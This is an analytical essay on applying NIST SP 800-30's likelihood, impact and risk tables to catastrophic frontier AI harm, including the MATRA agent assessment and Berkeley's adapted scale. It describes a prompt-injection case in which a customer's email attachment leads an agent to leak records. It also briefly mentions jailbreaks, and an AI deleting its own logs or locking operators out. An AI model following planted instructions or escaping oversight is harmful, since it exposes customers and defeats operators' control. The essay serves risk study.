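# Rating catastrophic AI harm with the NIST SP 800-30 risk tables

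## How SP 800-30 turns a threat into a risk rating

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually called SP 800-30, is the US federal government's guide to assessing information-security risk. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes security standards for the government's civilian computer systems. The guide covers harm that comes about through such systems, as when an intruder copies tax records, a flood puts a data center out of action, or an administrator mistakenly gives a colleague far too much access. Assessors rate how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, both on a five-level scale from Very Low to Very High. They then look up the two ratings in a table to find the level of risk. Managers use the resulting list of risks, ordered by priority, to decide what to deal with first.

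### Who wrote it and who has to use it

A task force wrote SP 800-30, with members from NIST, the Pentagon, the Committee on National Security Systems (which sets policy for the government's classified and military systems) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The partners wanted a single security framework for the whole federal government, and SP 800-30 was the last of five documents they had planned (NIST, 2012). A companion volume, SP 800-39, covers risk management as a whole: deciding how much risk an organization will tolerate, assessing the risks, responding to them and watching how they change. SP 800-30 gives the detail on assessment.

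NIST publishes SP 800-30 under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which made NIST responsible for federal security standards and guidelines. Congress overhauled the law in 2014, and NIST now calls it the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Federal Information Processing Standards bind federal agencies, which cannot waive them. Special publications such as SP 800-30 are guidance, and an agency has to follow one only where a binding standard or a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires it. NIST wrote SP 800-30 for all federal information systems except national security systems, though the officials in charge of those systems may adopt it. State, local and tribal governments and private companies may also use it voluntarily.

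NIST sets no requirements for how formal or rigorous an SP 800-30 assessment must be, which methods it uses or what its results look like. The tables are examples that an organization can adjust or replace, and NIST states that no single fixed risk model could serve everyone who uses the guide. Two agencies can therefore both follow SP 800-30 and rate the same danger differently.

The first edition of SP 800-30, *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002), laid out nine steps for assessing an IT system, from describing the system to writing up the results. One step already used a matrix to find the level of risk. The guide came out in July 2002, a few months before FISMA, and took its authority from older laws, chiefly the Computer Security Act of 1987. NIST withdrew it in September 2012, when the present version, Revision 1, replaced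 it.

Revision 1 has been in place for fourteen years. NIST still listed it as final in May 2026, though it had marked some newer guides as withdrawn. The revisions NIST has announced since then are to related documents. It finished a new version of SP 800-18, on security plans, in June 2026. In October it released a draft of SP 800-221, on how technology risk fits in with an organization's other risks, with comments due by December 7 (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026).

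### Threats and the harm they do

Information security traditionally protects three properties, all defined in FISMA. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people who need it can get it reliably and on time. A stolen database is a loss of confidentiality, a falsified medical record is a loss of integrity, and a crashed payment system is a loss of availability.

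NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, requires agencies to grade the potential damage from each kind of loss as Low, Moderate or High. One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military base. The potential impact is High if outsiders falsify the sensor data or cut it off, but there is no impact if they only read it. A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest grade among them, which NIST calls the "high water mark".

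SP 800-30 takes its vocabulary of harm from FIPS 199, including the phrase "severe or catastrophic adverse effect". Impact is High when a loss could have such an effect on an organization's operations, its assets or individuals. The examples are an organization that can no longer perform one or more of its primary functions, major damage to its assets, major financial loss, and harm to individuals that involves loss of life or life-threatening injuries. None of these examples has a numerical threshold. "Catastrophic" here describes harm to an organization and the people who depend on it, so the term covers an office that cannot do its main job for long enough.

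SP 800-30 rates threat events, which are events or circumstances that could cause harm through an information system. Each event has at least one threat source, which may be an attacker, a person who makes a mistake, equipment that fails, or a disaster outside the organization's control. The same event can have different sources. In NIST's example, a server going offline could be caused by an outside attacker, a malicious administrator, an honest error, a hardware fault or a power cut. Whether the event then does harm depends on vulnerabilities, such as an unfixed software flaw, and on what NIST calls predisposing conditions, such as a building's location on a flood plain. A predisposing condition can also make harm less likely, as when a computer has no network connection through which it could be attacked.

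Organizations can assess risk at three tiers. Tier 1 is the organization as a whole, where leaders decide on policy and budgets. Tier 2 is a mission or business process, such as paying pensions. Tier 3 is a single information system. NIST observes that traditional assessments tend to stay at Tier 3 and so miss dangers that appear only at higher tiers, such as when a core function depends on connections among many systems.

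### How likely the event is

Assessors rate how likely the event is to happen and how likely it is to cause harm if it happens, then combine the two ratings into an overall likelihood.

SP 800-30 has two scales for the chance that the event happens. Table G-2 is for attacks, and the assessor considers the adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. If an attack needs more skill than any known adversary has, and the adversaries know it, NIST does not expect them to try. Table G-3 is for accidents, errors and acts of nature. It includes yearly frequencies because such events often leave a record that assessors can count.

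| Level | Score, 0–100 | Score, 0–10 | G-2: an adversary starts the event | G-3: an accident, error or act of nature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 96–100 | 10 | Almost certain | Almost certain, or more than 100 times a year |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | Highly likely | Highly likely, or 10 to 100 times a year |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | Somewhat likely | Somewhat likely, or 1 to 10 times a year |
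| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Unlikely | Unlikely, or less than once a year but more than once in 10 years |
| Very Low | 0–4 | 0 | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely, or less than once in 10 years |

The scales for harm and risk use the same words and the same two sets of scores. The words form an ordinal scale, which places High above Moderate but doesn't define how far above. The scores let an assessor make finer distinctions, such as between two Moderate events scored 30 and 70. NIST calls the scores semi-quantitative, meaning that they can be interpreted only within the assessment that produced them. The lookup tables use the words, and NIST gives no formula for combining the scores because organizations weight the factors differently.

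According to a footnote in SP 800-30, likelihood is "a likelihood score" that assessors assign from the available evidence, their experience and their judgment. It is not a probability in the statistical sense, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80 percent chance. For example, an accident that happens three times a year on average has about a 95 percent chance of happening at least once in a given year, if the accidents are independent of one another, but G-3 places it at Moderate, with a score between 21 and 79.

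The assessor next uses Table G-4 to rate how likely the event is to do harm once it has begun. The levels again run from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", and the assessor weighs the vulnerabilities, the predisposing conditions and the safeguards in place. The amount of harm doesn't count at this step, so an event that is almost certain to cause a trivial nuisance gets a Very High. If the assessor finds no vulnerability to an event, it gets a Very Low, and the assessor can set it aside until the next assessment.

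Table G-5 then combines the two ratings into the overall likelihood. The rows give the likelihood that the event happens, and the columns give the likelihood that it causes harm if it happens. VL stands for Very Low, L for Low, M for Moderate, H for High and VH for Very High.

| Event happens ↓ / Harm follows → | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very High** | L | M | H | VH | VH |
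| **High** | L | M | M | H | VH |
| **Moderate** | L | L | M | M | H |
| **Low** | VL | L | L | M | M |
| **Very Low** | VL | VL | L | L | L |

Table G-5 is symmetrical, so a rare event that nearly always does harm gets the same overall likelihood as a common one that seldom does. The table also doesn't combine ratings the way probabilities multiply. The chance that two things both happen can never exceed the smaller of their two chances, so if an attack has a 20 percent chance of happening and is certain to do harm, the chance of harm is 20 percent. But G-5 combines Low and Very High into Moderate, which is higher than the lower of the two ratings.

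G-5 is only one way to combine the two ratings, and NIST lists several others. An organization could take the higher rating, the lower, or a weighted average. It could also use only the likelihood that the event happens, assuming that harm always follows, or only the likelihood of harm, assuming that adversaries will attack wherever they can do damage. The choice reflects how much risk and uncertainty the organization is willing to accept, and NIST expects it to put the rule in writing.

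### How much harm it would do

Before rating the harm, assessors work out what it would consist of. Table H-2 is a checklist with five headings:

- harm to operations, such as being unable to perform a function on time or to restore it afterwards;
- harm to assets, such as lost equipment or intellectual property;
- harm to individuals, from identity theft to loss of life;
- harm to other organizations, such as financial costs or damaged trust;
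- harm to the Nation, which includes the incapacitation of a critical infrastructure sector and the loss of government continuity.

FIPS 199 covers only harm to operations, assets and individuals. SP 800-30 adds harm to other organizations and to the Nation. These additions matter for anyone who wants to use the guide on large dangers, since they show that NIST meant the assessment to include harm outside the organization.

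Table H-3 then turns the harm into an impact level. It keeps the three levels of FIPS 199, with nearly the same wording, and adds one below them and one above.

| Impact level | Expected effect | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | No separate examples |
| High | One severe or catastrophic effect | The organization cannot perform one or more primary functions; major damage or financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
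| Moderate | A serious effect | Primary functions continue but work much less well; significant damage or financial loss; significant harm to people, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| Low | A limited effect | Primary functions continue but work noticeably less well; minor damage, loss or harm |
| Very Low | A negligible effect | No separate examples |

When an event would harm several assets, the assessor records the highest impact level among them. High and Very High differ in the number of severe or catastrophic effects, with "a" single effect rated High and "multiple" effects rated Very High. Very High is the top level, however large the effects are.

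### From likelihood and impact to risk

Table I-2 is a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood rating and an impact rating into one risk rating. The rows are the overall likelihood from Table G-5, and the columns are the impact level from Table H-3. The cells use the same abbreviations as before.

| Overall likelihood ↓ / Impact level → | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
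| **Very High** | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| **High** | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| **Moderate** | VL | L | M | M | H |
| **Low** | VL | L | L | L | M |
| **Very Low** | VL | VL | VL | L | L |

Unlike G-5, this table treats its two inputs differently. Likelihood can lower the risk below the impact level but never raise it above, so an almost certain event with a negligible effect is rated Very Low. The top two rows are identical, so raising the overall likelihood from High to Very High changes nothing. An event with Very High impact and Very Low likelihood is rated Low. An organization that ranks its risks by this table would put that event below a Moderate one, however bad its "multiple severe or catastrophic" effects would be.

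NIST allows one exception to the rule that impact caps the risk. When many systems fail together, or the same harm keeps recurring, several Moderate risks can add up to something worse than Moderate. Assessors can handle recurring harm by defining the threat event as the whole series and rating the cumulative damage. If too many risks receive the same level, NIST suggests sorting them by further questions, such as how much of the harm would be immediate and how much would come later.

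### A worked case: ransomware on a benefits system

Suppose a government agency pays disability benefits through a single computer system. The threat event is a ransomware attack, in which criminals break in, encrypt the agency's files and demand money for the key. Every lookup in this example uses SP 800-30's default tables.

The assessors first consider the attackers. Criminal groups have the skill, want money, and have hit similar agencies in the past year. An attack is therefore highly likely, which is High in Table G-2, or 8 on the shorter scale. The assessors then consider the defenses. The agency has offline backups and has trained its staff to spot suspicious email, but one old server still lacks its security updates. An attack, once begun, is somewhat likely to do harm, which is Moderate in Table G-4. In Table G-5, the High row and the Moderate column meet at Moderate, which is the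 overall likelihood.

The assessors use the checklist in Table H-2 to identify the possible harms. The agency could not pay benefits on time, which is harm to operations. Claimants might miss rent or medicine, and the attackers might publish their medical records, which is harm to individuals. Rebuilding the system would cost money. The assessors judge that payments would stop for several weeks. Because paying benefits is the agency's primary function, this counts as a severe effect, and the impact level is High. In Table I-2, Moderate likelihood and High impact give a Moderate risk rating for ransomware on the benefits system.

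A change in one input does not always change the risk rating. If the agency discovers that its backups do not work, and the assessors raise the likelihood of harm from Moderate to High, the overall likelihood and the risk both become High. If the agency instead repairs the old server, and the assessors lower the likelihood of harm from Moderate to Low, the risk stays Moderate even though the agency is safer, because High and Low still combine to Moderate in Table G-5. The rating also depends on the rule for combining the two likelihoods. NIST permits an agency to take the higher of the two, which would make the overall likelihood High and the same attack a High risk.

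The rating is therefore only the last entry in a longer record. NIST's template for attacks has thirteen columns, which start with the event and its sources, then cover the adversary's capability and intent and the vulnerabilities, and end with the overall likelihood, the impact and the risk. NIST also wants assessors to explain their ratings and state the uncertainties. A manager who sees "Moderate" can then trace it to the judgments about the old server and the several weeks without payments, and disagree with either.

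### Frontier AI and NIST's AI framework

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People fear that it could cause catastrophes far worse than a few weeks without benefit payments: a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, cyberattacks that disable power or water across a country, or AI systems that pursue their own aims and that nobody can correct or shut down any longer. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Much like SP 800-30, it defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. But it has no counterpart to H-3 or I-2, so organizations have to supply their own scales and decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's security guidance has also been moving toward AI. In August 2025 NIST asked for comments on a plan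 to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and in its October 2026 notice on SP 800-221 it listed "super intelligence" among the fields that technology risk management spans. But an assessor of frontier AI who wants a ready-made NIST table that turns likelihood and harm into a level of risk still has to borrow the one in SP 800-30, along with an impact scale written for organizations and their information systems.

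## What the tables assume about damage and recovery

An assessor who uses SP 800-30's impact scale for frontier AI also adopts the assumptions behind it. SP 800-30 never states that harm will be limited in size and that an organization can repair it and carry on. Its definitions, examples and rules only partly suggest this, since they also allow for deaths and for functions that nobody manages to restore. The guide assumes much more firmly that harm begins with a failure of information security, which leaves out some of the worst things that people could do with AI.

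### How large the harm can be

SP 800-30 sets an upper bound on risk, but not on harm. In section 2.3.1, NIST writes that for a discrete risk, such as that of one system supporting one well-defined process, the worst-case impact sets the upper limit of the overall risk. The risk matrix follows the same rule. The rule doesn't limit the impact itself, so if the worst case is a million deaths, the risk can be that severe.

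The rule works only if someone can identify the worst case. NIST's example is the high water mark of FIPS 199, which works for a payroll system because the agency knows what information the system holds. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no comparable inventory, because it cannot know in advance everything users will ask the model to do.

NIST concedes that the bound can fail when risks coincide or recur, because the total may then exceed the organization's "risk capacity". It adds in an appendix that a risk likely to set off others deserves higher priority. Both exceptions concern harms that add up, each of which the organization might have managed alone. They don't fit a single event on the scale of a pandemic well, unless the assessor breaks it into the many failures it would cause.

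Table H-3 doesn't set an upper limit on harm either. Two severe effects are enough for a Very High rating, so a data-center fire that kills a technician and stops an agency's main work can qualify. Because the scale doesn't distinguish sizes of harm above that point, a pandemic that kills millions gets the same rating as the fire, which is a problem for any ranking that includes both.

### Whether anyone can repair it

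The evidence that the tables assume recovery is mostly in the details. H-3 grades harm to operations by the "extent and duration" of the lost capability, and a duration normally has an end. NIST's example of how an assessor might describe a disaster's severity is a Category 5 hurricane that disables critical systems for three weeks. The suggested inputs to the impact rating include contingency and disaster recovery plans, and the total impact includes the cost of recovery. These details suit an organization that expects to resume work eventually, but none is an explicit statement that it will.

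However, Table H-2's list of harms includes loss of life and the inability to restore a function or to perform it in the future. Permanent harm is routine in information security. Nobody can bring back a patient who died because a hospital's records were wrong, or make a leaked medical file secret again.

The H-2 entry on inability to restore functions covers permanent loss, but it also covers functions that are not restored in good time, with enough confidence or correctness, or within planned resources. A payment service that comes back a month late and over budget therefore belongs under the same entry as one that never comes back. H-3 doesn't mark permanence separately either.

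NIST SP 800-30 links harm to recovery most directly in section 2.3.3, on methods of analysis. It notes that a particular harm might occur at most once in the period under assessment, or perhaps repeatedly, depending on the nature of the harm and how the organization recovers. A flood cannot destroy the same server room twice in a year unless somebody rebuilds it in between. NIST says that more rigorous techniques can account for this, such as attack trees and fault trees, which map the routes to a failure. But the lookup tables work the same way whether a harm can occur only once or repeatedly.

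The advice on cumulative loss could make a permanent harm look smaller. NIST suggests that assessors deciding among similar risks add up the expected losses from a threat that can occur more than once. A disaster that ends an organization can enter that sum only once, and it will seem modest beside a string of smaller losses unless the assessor also counts the years of work the organization would have done. The assessor can count them under a question about future impact in the same appendix, where NIST also warns leaders to consider whether an urgent need today justifies "jeopardizing the future capabilities" of the organization. But the assessor has to combine that question with the one about cumulative loss.

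### Events without a track record

Recovery also matters for likelihood, because people can count how often something happens only if they survive it and it happens again. For accidents and natural events, NIST bases likelihood on "historical evidence, empirical data, or other factors". The lowest band in Table G-3 covers everything rarer than once in ten years, so it includes both a flood that comes every twenty years and a catastrophe that has never happened.

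The words "other factors" let an assessor use judgment, and NIST doesn't require a record of past events. Where likelihood is very uncertain, as with highly capable attackers, NIST lets an organization assume the worst case, that the event is certain to happen in the foreseeable future. It also lets an organization assume that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. These two assumptions could put the same AI catastrophe at opposite ends of the likelihood scale.

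Assessors can also exclude an unprecedented event before rating it. Table E-4 grades the relevance of a threat event by who has seen or described it. "Confirmed" means the organization has seen it happen, and "possible" means a somewhat credible source has described it. NIST expects organizations with a high tolerance for risk to want substantive evidence before they take an event seriously, and an event they judge irrelevant gets no further consideration. An AI developer with a high tolerance for risk could therefore follow the guide and still exclude a novel catastrophe for lack of such evidence.

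Adapting the tables would answer much of this criticism. NIST intends the scales only as a starting point, so an organization can change most of the assumptions about size, recovery and history. For example, a developer could add an impact level above Very High, split the lowest likelihood band, or assume the worst case throughout. The link to information security is harder to remove, because an assessor who drops it is no longer assessing information security risk.

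### Where the assumptions fit: an AI agent in a small business

Much of what can go wrong with AI fits the model of a security failure inside an organization. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) adapts ideas from SP 800-30 to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. It models a developer who runs a small online booking business with the help of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web, answer customers' email, and write to the database that holds the firm's bookings, invoices and customer records.

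The MATRA assessment starts with impact. For each asset, the people responsible for the system judge how much it would harm the business if a given threat source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The three impact grades are defined partly by recovery, which is straightforward at Low, takes effort and extra resources at Moderate, and is "prolonged or potentially impossible" at High. MATRA is thus explicit about what a reader has to infer from H-3, although its High grade still covers both slow recovery and no recovery.

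Van hamme and colleagues arrived at nine scenarios and rated the impact of eight of them High. For likelihood, they broke each scenario down into the steps that all have to succeed. They rated each step by its easiest route and the whole scenario by its least likely step. A three-by-three matrix then gave a risk score from 1 to 9. They worked through three scenarios in detail:

| What happens | Threat source | Default risk | Added safeguard | Risk afterwards |
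|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends out other customers' records | Malicious customer | Very High (9) | Approved list of email recipients and filtering of the agent's replies | Moderate (3) |
| An enormous database query takes the platform down | Competitor | Very High (9) | Limits on queries and connections | Moderate (3) |
| The agent cancels the wrong bookings | Accident | High (6) | Read-only access to the database | Moderate (3) |

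The malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email, and the agent follows them. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access does not lower the rating, because the tool that sends messages runs outside the sandbox. In the accident, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent's command leaves out "unpaid" and also cancels paid bookings, which triggers refunds and corrupts the revenue reports.

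The accident requires only a small extension of SP 800-30. NIST's accidental threat sources are people who make mistakes, and its structural ones are equipment and software that fail outside their expected operating conditions. An agent that misunderstands a routine request fits neither category, so Van hamme and colleagues added "automated process failure" to the accidental sources and then continued the assessment as before.

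The ratings are expert judgments about a modeled business, and they can change depending on the rules used to assign them. In the impact matrix, accidental corruption of the database has a Moderate impact. But each scenario is assigned the highest impact that any threat source could cause, so the wrongly cancelled bookings are rated High. With a Moderate impact, their risk would be Moderate (4) instead of High (6).

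Even so, the method suits the case, because every scenario starts with a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a system that the developer controls, and the developer can add the safeguard. Recovery may be incomplete even here, since leaked customer records can't be made private again. But the harm is confined to one small firm and its customers.

### A breached system and a harmful working one

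Suppose a company sells access to a frontier AI model. A customer asks the model for help making a pathogen, the model helps, and the customer releases the pathogen, killing a great many people. Nobody broke into the company's systems, altered its data or interrupted its service. The model answered questions about biology, as its developer built it to do.

NIST defines the impact level as the harm that follows from unauthorized disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or from the loss of information or of a system's availability. On a strict reading the deaths do not count, because no such loss caused them. The trouble also starts well before the impact rating:

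| What the assessor rates | What the scale or definition covers | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary's intent (Table D-4) | How badly the adversary wants to disrupt, steal from or destroy the organization's systems and functions | The customer wants the service to keep running |
| The adversary's targeting (Table D-5) | How persistently the adversary pursues particular organizations | Any sufficiently capable model would do |
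| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit | None, if the model works as built |

NIST does not expect adversaries to start an event if they are not targeting the organization. It also excludes any event with no related vulnerability or predisposing condition, so an assessor who follows the text closely may never reach the impact table.

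If a spy instead copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and used them to make the same pathogen, SP 800-30 would apply at every step. The theft would be an unauthorized disclosure by an adversary who had targeted the company. The assessor could then count the deaths as a consequence, although the victims are the same in both cases and the theft is the only difference.

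SP 800-30 can still be read to cover a paying customer who misuses the model. Its glossary includes unauthorized "use" of information and systems in information security risk. If the company's terms forbid work on weapons, the customer's use is arguably unauthorized, and the assessor can treat a missing safeguard as a weakness in the company's internal controls. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, fits even better because the customer has defeated a control. Table H-3 also supports this reading because it ties a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect" to the threat event as a whole, whereas FIPS 199 ties it to a particular loss, such as disrupted access to a system.

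This reading is workable, but it makes the rating depend on the company's terms of service, even though the danger does not. If the terms permit the request, or the company publishes the weights for anyone to run, the use is no longer unauthorized. NIST's definition of impact level also leaves out "use", so the assessor would have to add it. NIST comes closest to covering misuse when it mentions threats "directed through organizations" against other organizations or the Nation, but its definition of a threat still requires unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure or modification, or a denial of service.

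These definitions would partly cover an AI system that escapes its operators' control. If an agent deletes its own logs or locks its operators out, it has damaged integrity and availability, and an assessor can rate the event much as if a malicious employee had caused it. An agent that does damage with permissions its operators deliberately gave it is a harder case, more like that of the paying customer.

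Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) draw a similar boundary in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. They separate safety, which concerns unintended failures, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks on integrity, confidentiality or availability, and argue that the two need different kinds of assessment. Harm caused by the paying customer fits neither definition, because it is deliberate but leaves the model's own security intact. Huang and colleagues list misuse among the threats to AI systems, but their definition of security does not clearly cover misuse that leaves the system uncompromised.

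### Who bears the loss

Even if it were settled what counts as a breach, most of the victims would still be outside the organization doing the rating. H-2 counts harm to other organizations and to the Nation, but the organization remains the point of reference. NIST says the level of risk represents "the degree to which organizations are threatened" by an event. When NIST announced the guide, it described the individuals at risk as those who belong to the organization or whom it serves, and said the risks extend to the nation "in some cases". H-2 itself refers to individuals without that restriction, so people abroad who die in a pandemic can count there, but it has no heading for harm to the world.

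The scale for accidents, Table D-6, is narrower. It rates an accident's range of effects by how much of the organization's own computing resources it involves, from few or none to almost all. If a company's AI model harmed people elsewhere but left the company's computers running, the accident would get the lowest rating.

MATRA takes an even narrower view of harm. Van hamme and colleagues count the booking platform's customers among the developer's assets, because an attacker could use the agent's trusted channel to trick them into revealing their passwords. The paper's impact grades cover disruption, financial loss and reputation, but not deaths, which Table H-3 includes. The omission is reasonable for a booking platform, but a frontier AI developer who copied the grades would leave out the harm that matters most.

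Who may accept the risk also matters. In NIST's scheme, a senior official or executive formally accepts responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk, including risk to other organizations and the Nation. This makes some sense for a federal agency, which answers to the public. But a private AI developer that adopts the guide voluntarily sets its own tolerance, and the people who would bear most of the harm have no part in the decision. Table H-3 puts no limit on harm, but an assessor who counts only the company's own losses imposes one, because the company cannot lose more than everything it has, however much others lose.

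Two organizations can therefore assess the same catastrophe differently. If attackers use an AI model to plan an assault on a power grid, the electric utility suffers a breach, and its assessors can rate everything that follows, including the incapacitation of a whole infrastructure sector. The model's developer, unlike the utility, could change the model, but it may find no security failure of its own to assess.

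## First view: keep the federal scale and add AI risk factors

The smallest repair to SP 800-30 keeps its impact scale and adds a list of AI risk factors. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) provides such a list. Four researchers at UC Berkeley published it while NIST was still drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, and revised it in February 2023, a month after the framework came out. The paper copies Table H-3 almost word for word and adds, under High, features of AI systems that could lead to a catastrophe for society.

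### Why keep the table

NIST signaled in 2021 that it was open to covering catastrophic risks in the framework, but it wanted guidance that organizations could act on. Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write such guidance in depth, so they drafted pieces that NIST could insert unchanged. They wanted each piece to be easy to use, separable from the rest and relevant for about ten years. Each piece also had to work with existing standards, including SP 800-30, and with enterprise risk management, in which an organization manages its financial, legal, technical and other risks together.

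The strongest reason for keeping the table is that it fits with enterprise risk management. An organization that already rates floods and data breaches with H-3 can add an AI catastrophe to the list its executives already review, without teaching anyone a new scale. If it rates AI catastrophes on a separate scale, someone has to decide how a result on that scale compares with a High for ransomware before the catastrophe can go on the list that managers use to set budgets.

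Familiarity also matters because nobody has to follow NIST's AI guidance. Barrett and colleagues did expect some outside pressure, since insurers or courts might want to see that a developer had made reasonable use of the guidance, much as companies can already cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as evidence of due care. A company would probably find it easier to defend to them a federal scale with a few additions than one it invented.

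The authors also appeal to self-interest. Harm to society can reduce a company's sales, damage its reputation or expose it to legal liability, so even a company that counts only its own losses has some reason to consider that harm. The argument is persuasive for a scandal or a regional blackout, but not for harm far greater than anything the company could lose.

### The word "catastrophic" as a precedent

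Another advantage of Table H-3 was that it already contained the word "catastrophic", which the Berkeley researchers used in a comment to NIST on September 28, 2022. The second draft of the AI framework advised developers to stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can sufficiently reduce them. In *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and colleagues (2022) urged NIST to keep that advice and argued that NIST guidance already prompted organizations to look for potential catastrophes. The Cybersecurity Framework refers to a risk-assessment control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and that control refers to SP 800-30, where H-3 has criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

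H-3 is a precedent, but a weaker one than the comment suggests. The researchers describe it as covering such effects on individuals, organizations "or a society", although the table's term is "the Nation" and "society" comes from their own version. More importantly, under H-3, an agency suffers a "severe or catastrophic" effect if it can no longer perform one of its primary functions. The table does show that NIST was willing to use the word "catastrophic" and to count harm to the whole country. But H-3 only rates harm, so it has no bearing on whether anyone should stop building a technology.

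Barrett and colleagues also asked NIST to change the Playbook, a companion to the framework that suggests actions for each part of it. Their requests concerned Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of each impact. They asked NIST to list the Berkeley paper there as a reference. Their larger request was that NIST copy or adapt the paper's checklist of harms, together with the High level and its factors. They left out the other four levels and placed High under an instruction to look for scenarios with high consequences for society, so their proposal was closer to a prompt for finding such scenarios than a scale for rating them.

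### What the Berkeley scale changes

The adaptation makes one change to the wording of H-3, replacing "the Nation" with "the Nation or society as a whole" at every level. Barrett and colleagues took the phrase from the first draft of NIST's AI framework. It gives assessors a better basis for counting victims abroad, though "society" could still mean the society of a single country.

The only other change is the list of factors. It appears under High, but it also applies to Very High, because the description of Very High refers back to High for what counts as severe or catastrophic.

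| Factor | How it could lead to a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Correlated robustness failures, or other systemic risks, across high-stakes fields | Hospitals, power companies and banks rely on the same model, and it fails in all of them under the same unfamiliar conditions |
| Correlated bias | The same skewed judgment affects decisions about a large share of the population |
| Many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one | People turn a general-purpose model to ends its developer did not plan for, or use it to improve the most advanced AI systems again and again |
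| Mis-specified goals | A system pursues a crude stand-in for what its designers wanted, as when a social network's algorithm maximizes engagement by showing people extremist content |

In the original layout, correlated bias and the many unintended uses are examples under a broader factor, "other systemic impacts". A note explains what the authors mean by systemic, using five types of risk that they took from Richard Mallah and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies:

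- Accumulated risk: small harms add up over time to a major one.
- Accrued risk: a high-impact event is improbable in the short term, but its probability becomes significant over the medium term.
- Correlation risk: tests of a single system look fine, but harm emerges when a great many users or copies act in the same way.
- Latent risk: harm is absent in training and at release, then appears with new uses, changed conditions or a jump in the system's abilities.
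- Compounding risk: harm occurs only in combination with another problem or an unexpected condition.

The types can overlap, and the scale mentions all of them except latent risk. They add something new to SP 800-30, whose advice on accumulation covers many systems failing together or one harm recurring. The note gives assessors a term for a different problem, in which a model passes every test and does harm only when a million people consult it.

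Accrued risk, however, seems to belong under likelihood rather than impact. An event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in thirty years, if the years are independent. The damage is the same in either period, so an assessor who raises the impact level for accrued risk is recording a change in likelihood as a change in impact. Elsewhere in the paper, Barrett and colleagues suggest a better remedy, which is to ask whether any answer would change over a period longer than the next year.

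The authors also noticed a fault in H-3's description of Moderate harm. NIST calls it "serious" or "significant", which sounds closer to High than to Low. In a note, they recommend that NIST consider removing or replacing those words so that Moderate sits more evenly between its neighbors. They kept the words in their own version to avoid inconsistency with SP 800-30. An organization that wants its ratings to match everyone else's also has to adopt the scale's defects.

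### Misuse and scenarios that nobody can measure

In the Berkeley guidance, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to list misuse cases and enter them in the assessment as threat events before using the impact table. This preparation may be the most useful part of the guidance. The "adversary" can be an ordinary intended user who takes harmful actions with the system. For each case, the developer considers whether someone could attack the AI system or use it to attack something else.

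With this addition, an assessor can count the deaths when a paying customer uses a working model to make a pathogen, regardless of the company's terms of service. An organization could make this addition without adopting the AI risk factors, and it would fix one of the worst mismatches between SP 800-30 and AI.

Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors to keep novel and extreme events in view rather than concentrate on the most likely scenarios. This includes events whose probability or size assessors cannot yet measure, especially if the impact could be severe or catastrophic. Assessors therefore could not dismiss an event for lack of substantive evidence, as SP 800-30 allows. Barrett and colleagues suggest tracking such events in a risk register, a list of the risks an organization has identified. They want assessors to review the register at least once a year and decide beforehand which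 surprises should trigger a new assessment, such as the early arrival of much more powerful AI.

But an event that stays on the list still needs a risk rating. Barrett and colleagues adapted only the impact scale, so an organization that uses the rest of SP 800-30 will combine the adapted impact rating with a likelihood in the unchanged risk matrix, Table I-2. Suppose an assessor raises an event's impact from Moderate to High because of one of the factors. If the overall likelihood is Low or Moderate, the risk rating doesn't change. If the likelihood is Very Low, the risk goes from Very Low to Low. The factor makes a substantial difference only when the overall likelihood is High or Very High, where the risk goes from Moderate to High, and few people would rate an unprecedented catastrophe that likely.

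### From a scale to a longer list of factors

The Berkeley group later wrote a fuller guide for developers of large, state-of-the-art models, first published in 2023. The current version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), still recommends, under Map 5.1, a scale with criteria for severe or catastrophic impacts, "such as" the 2022 one, "or the factors listed below". Those factors come from the 2022 scale, but the wording presents them as an alternative to it.

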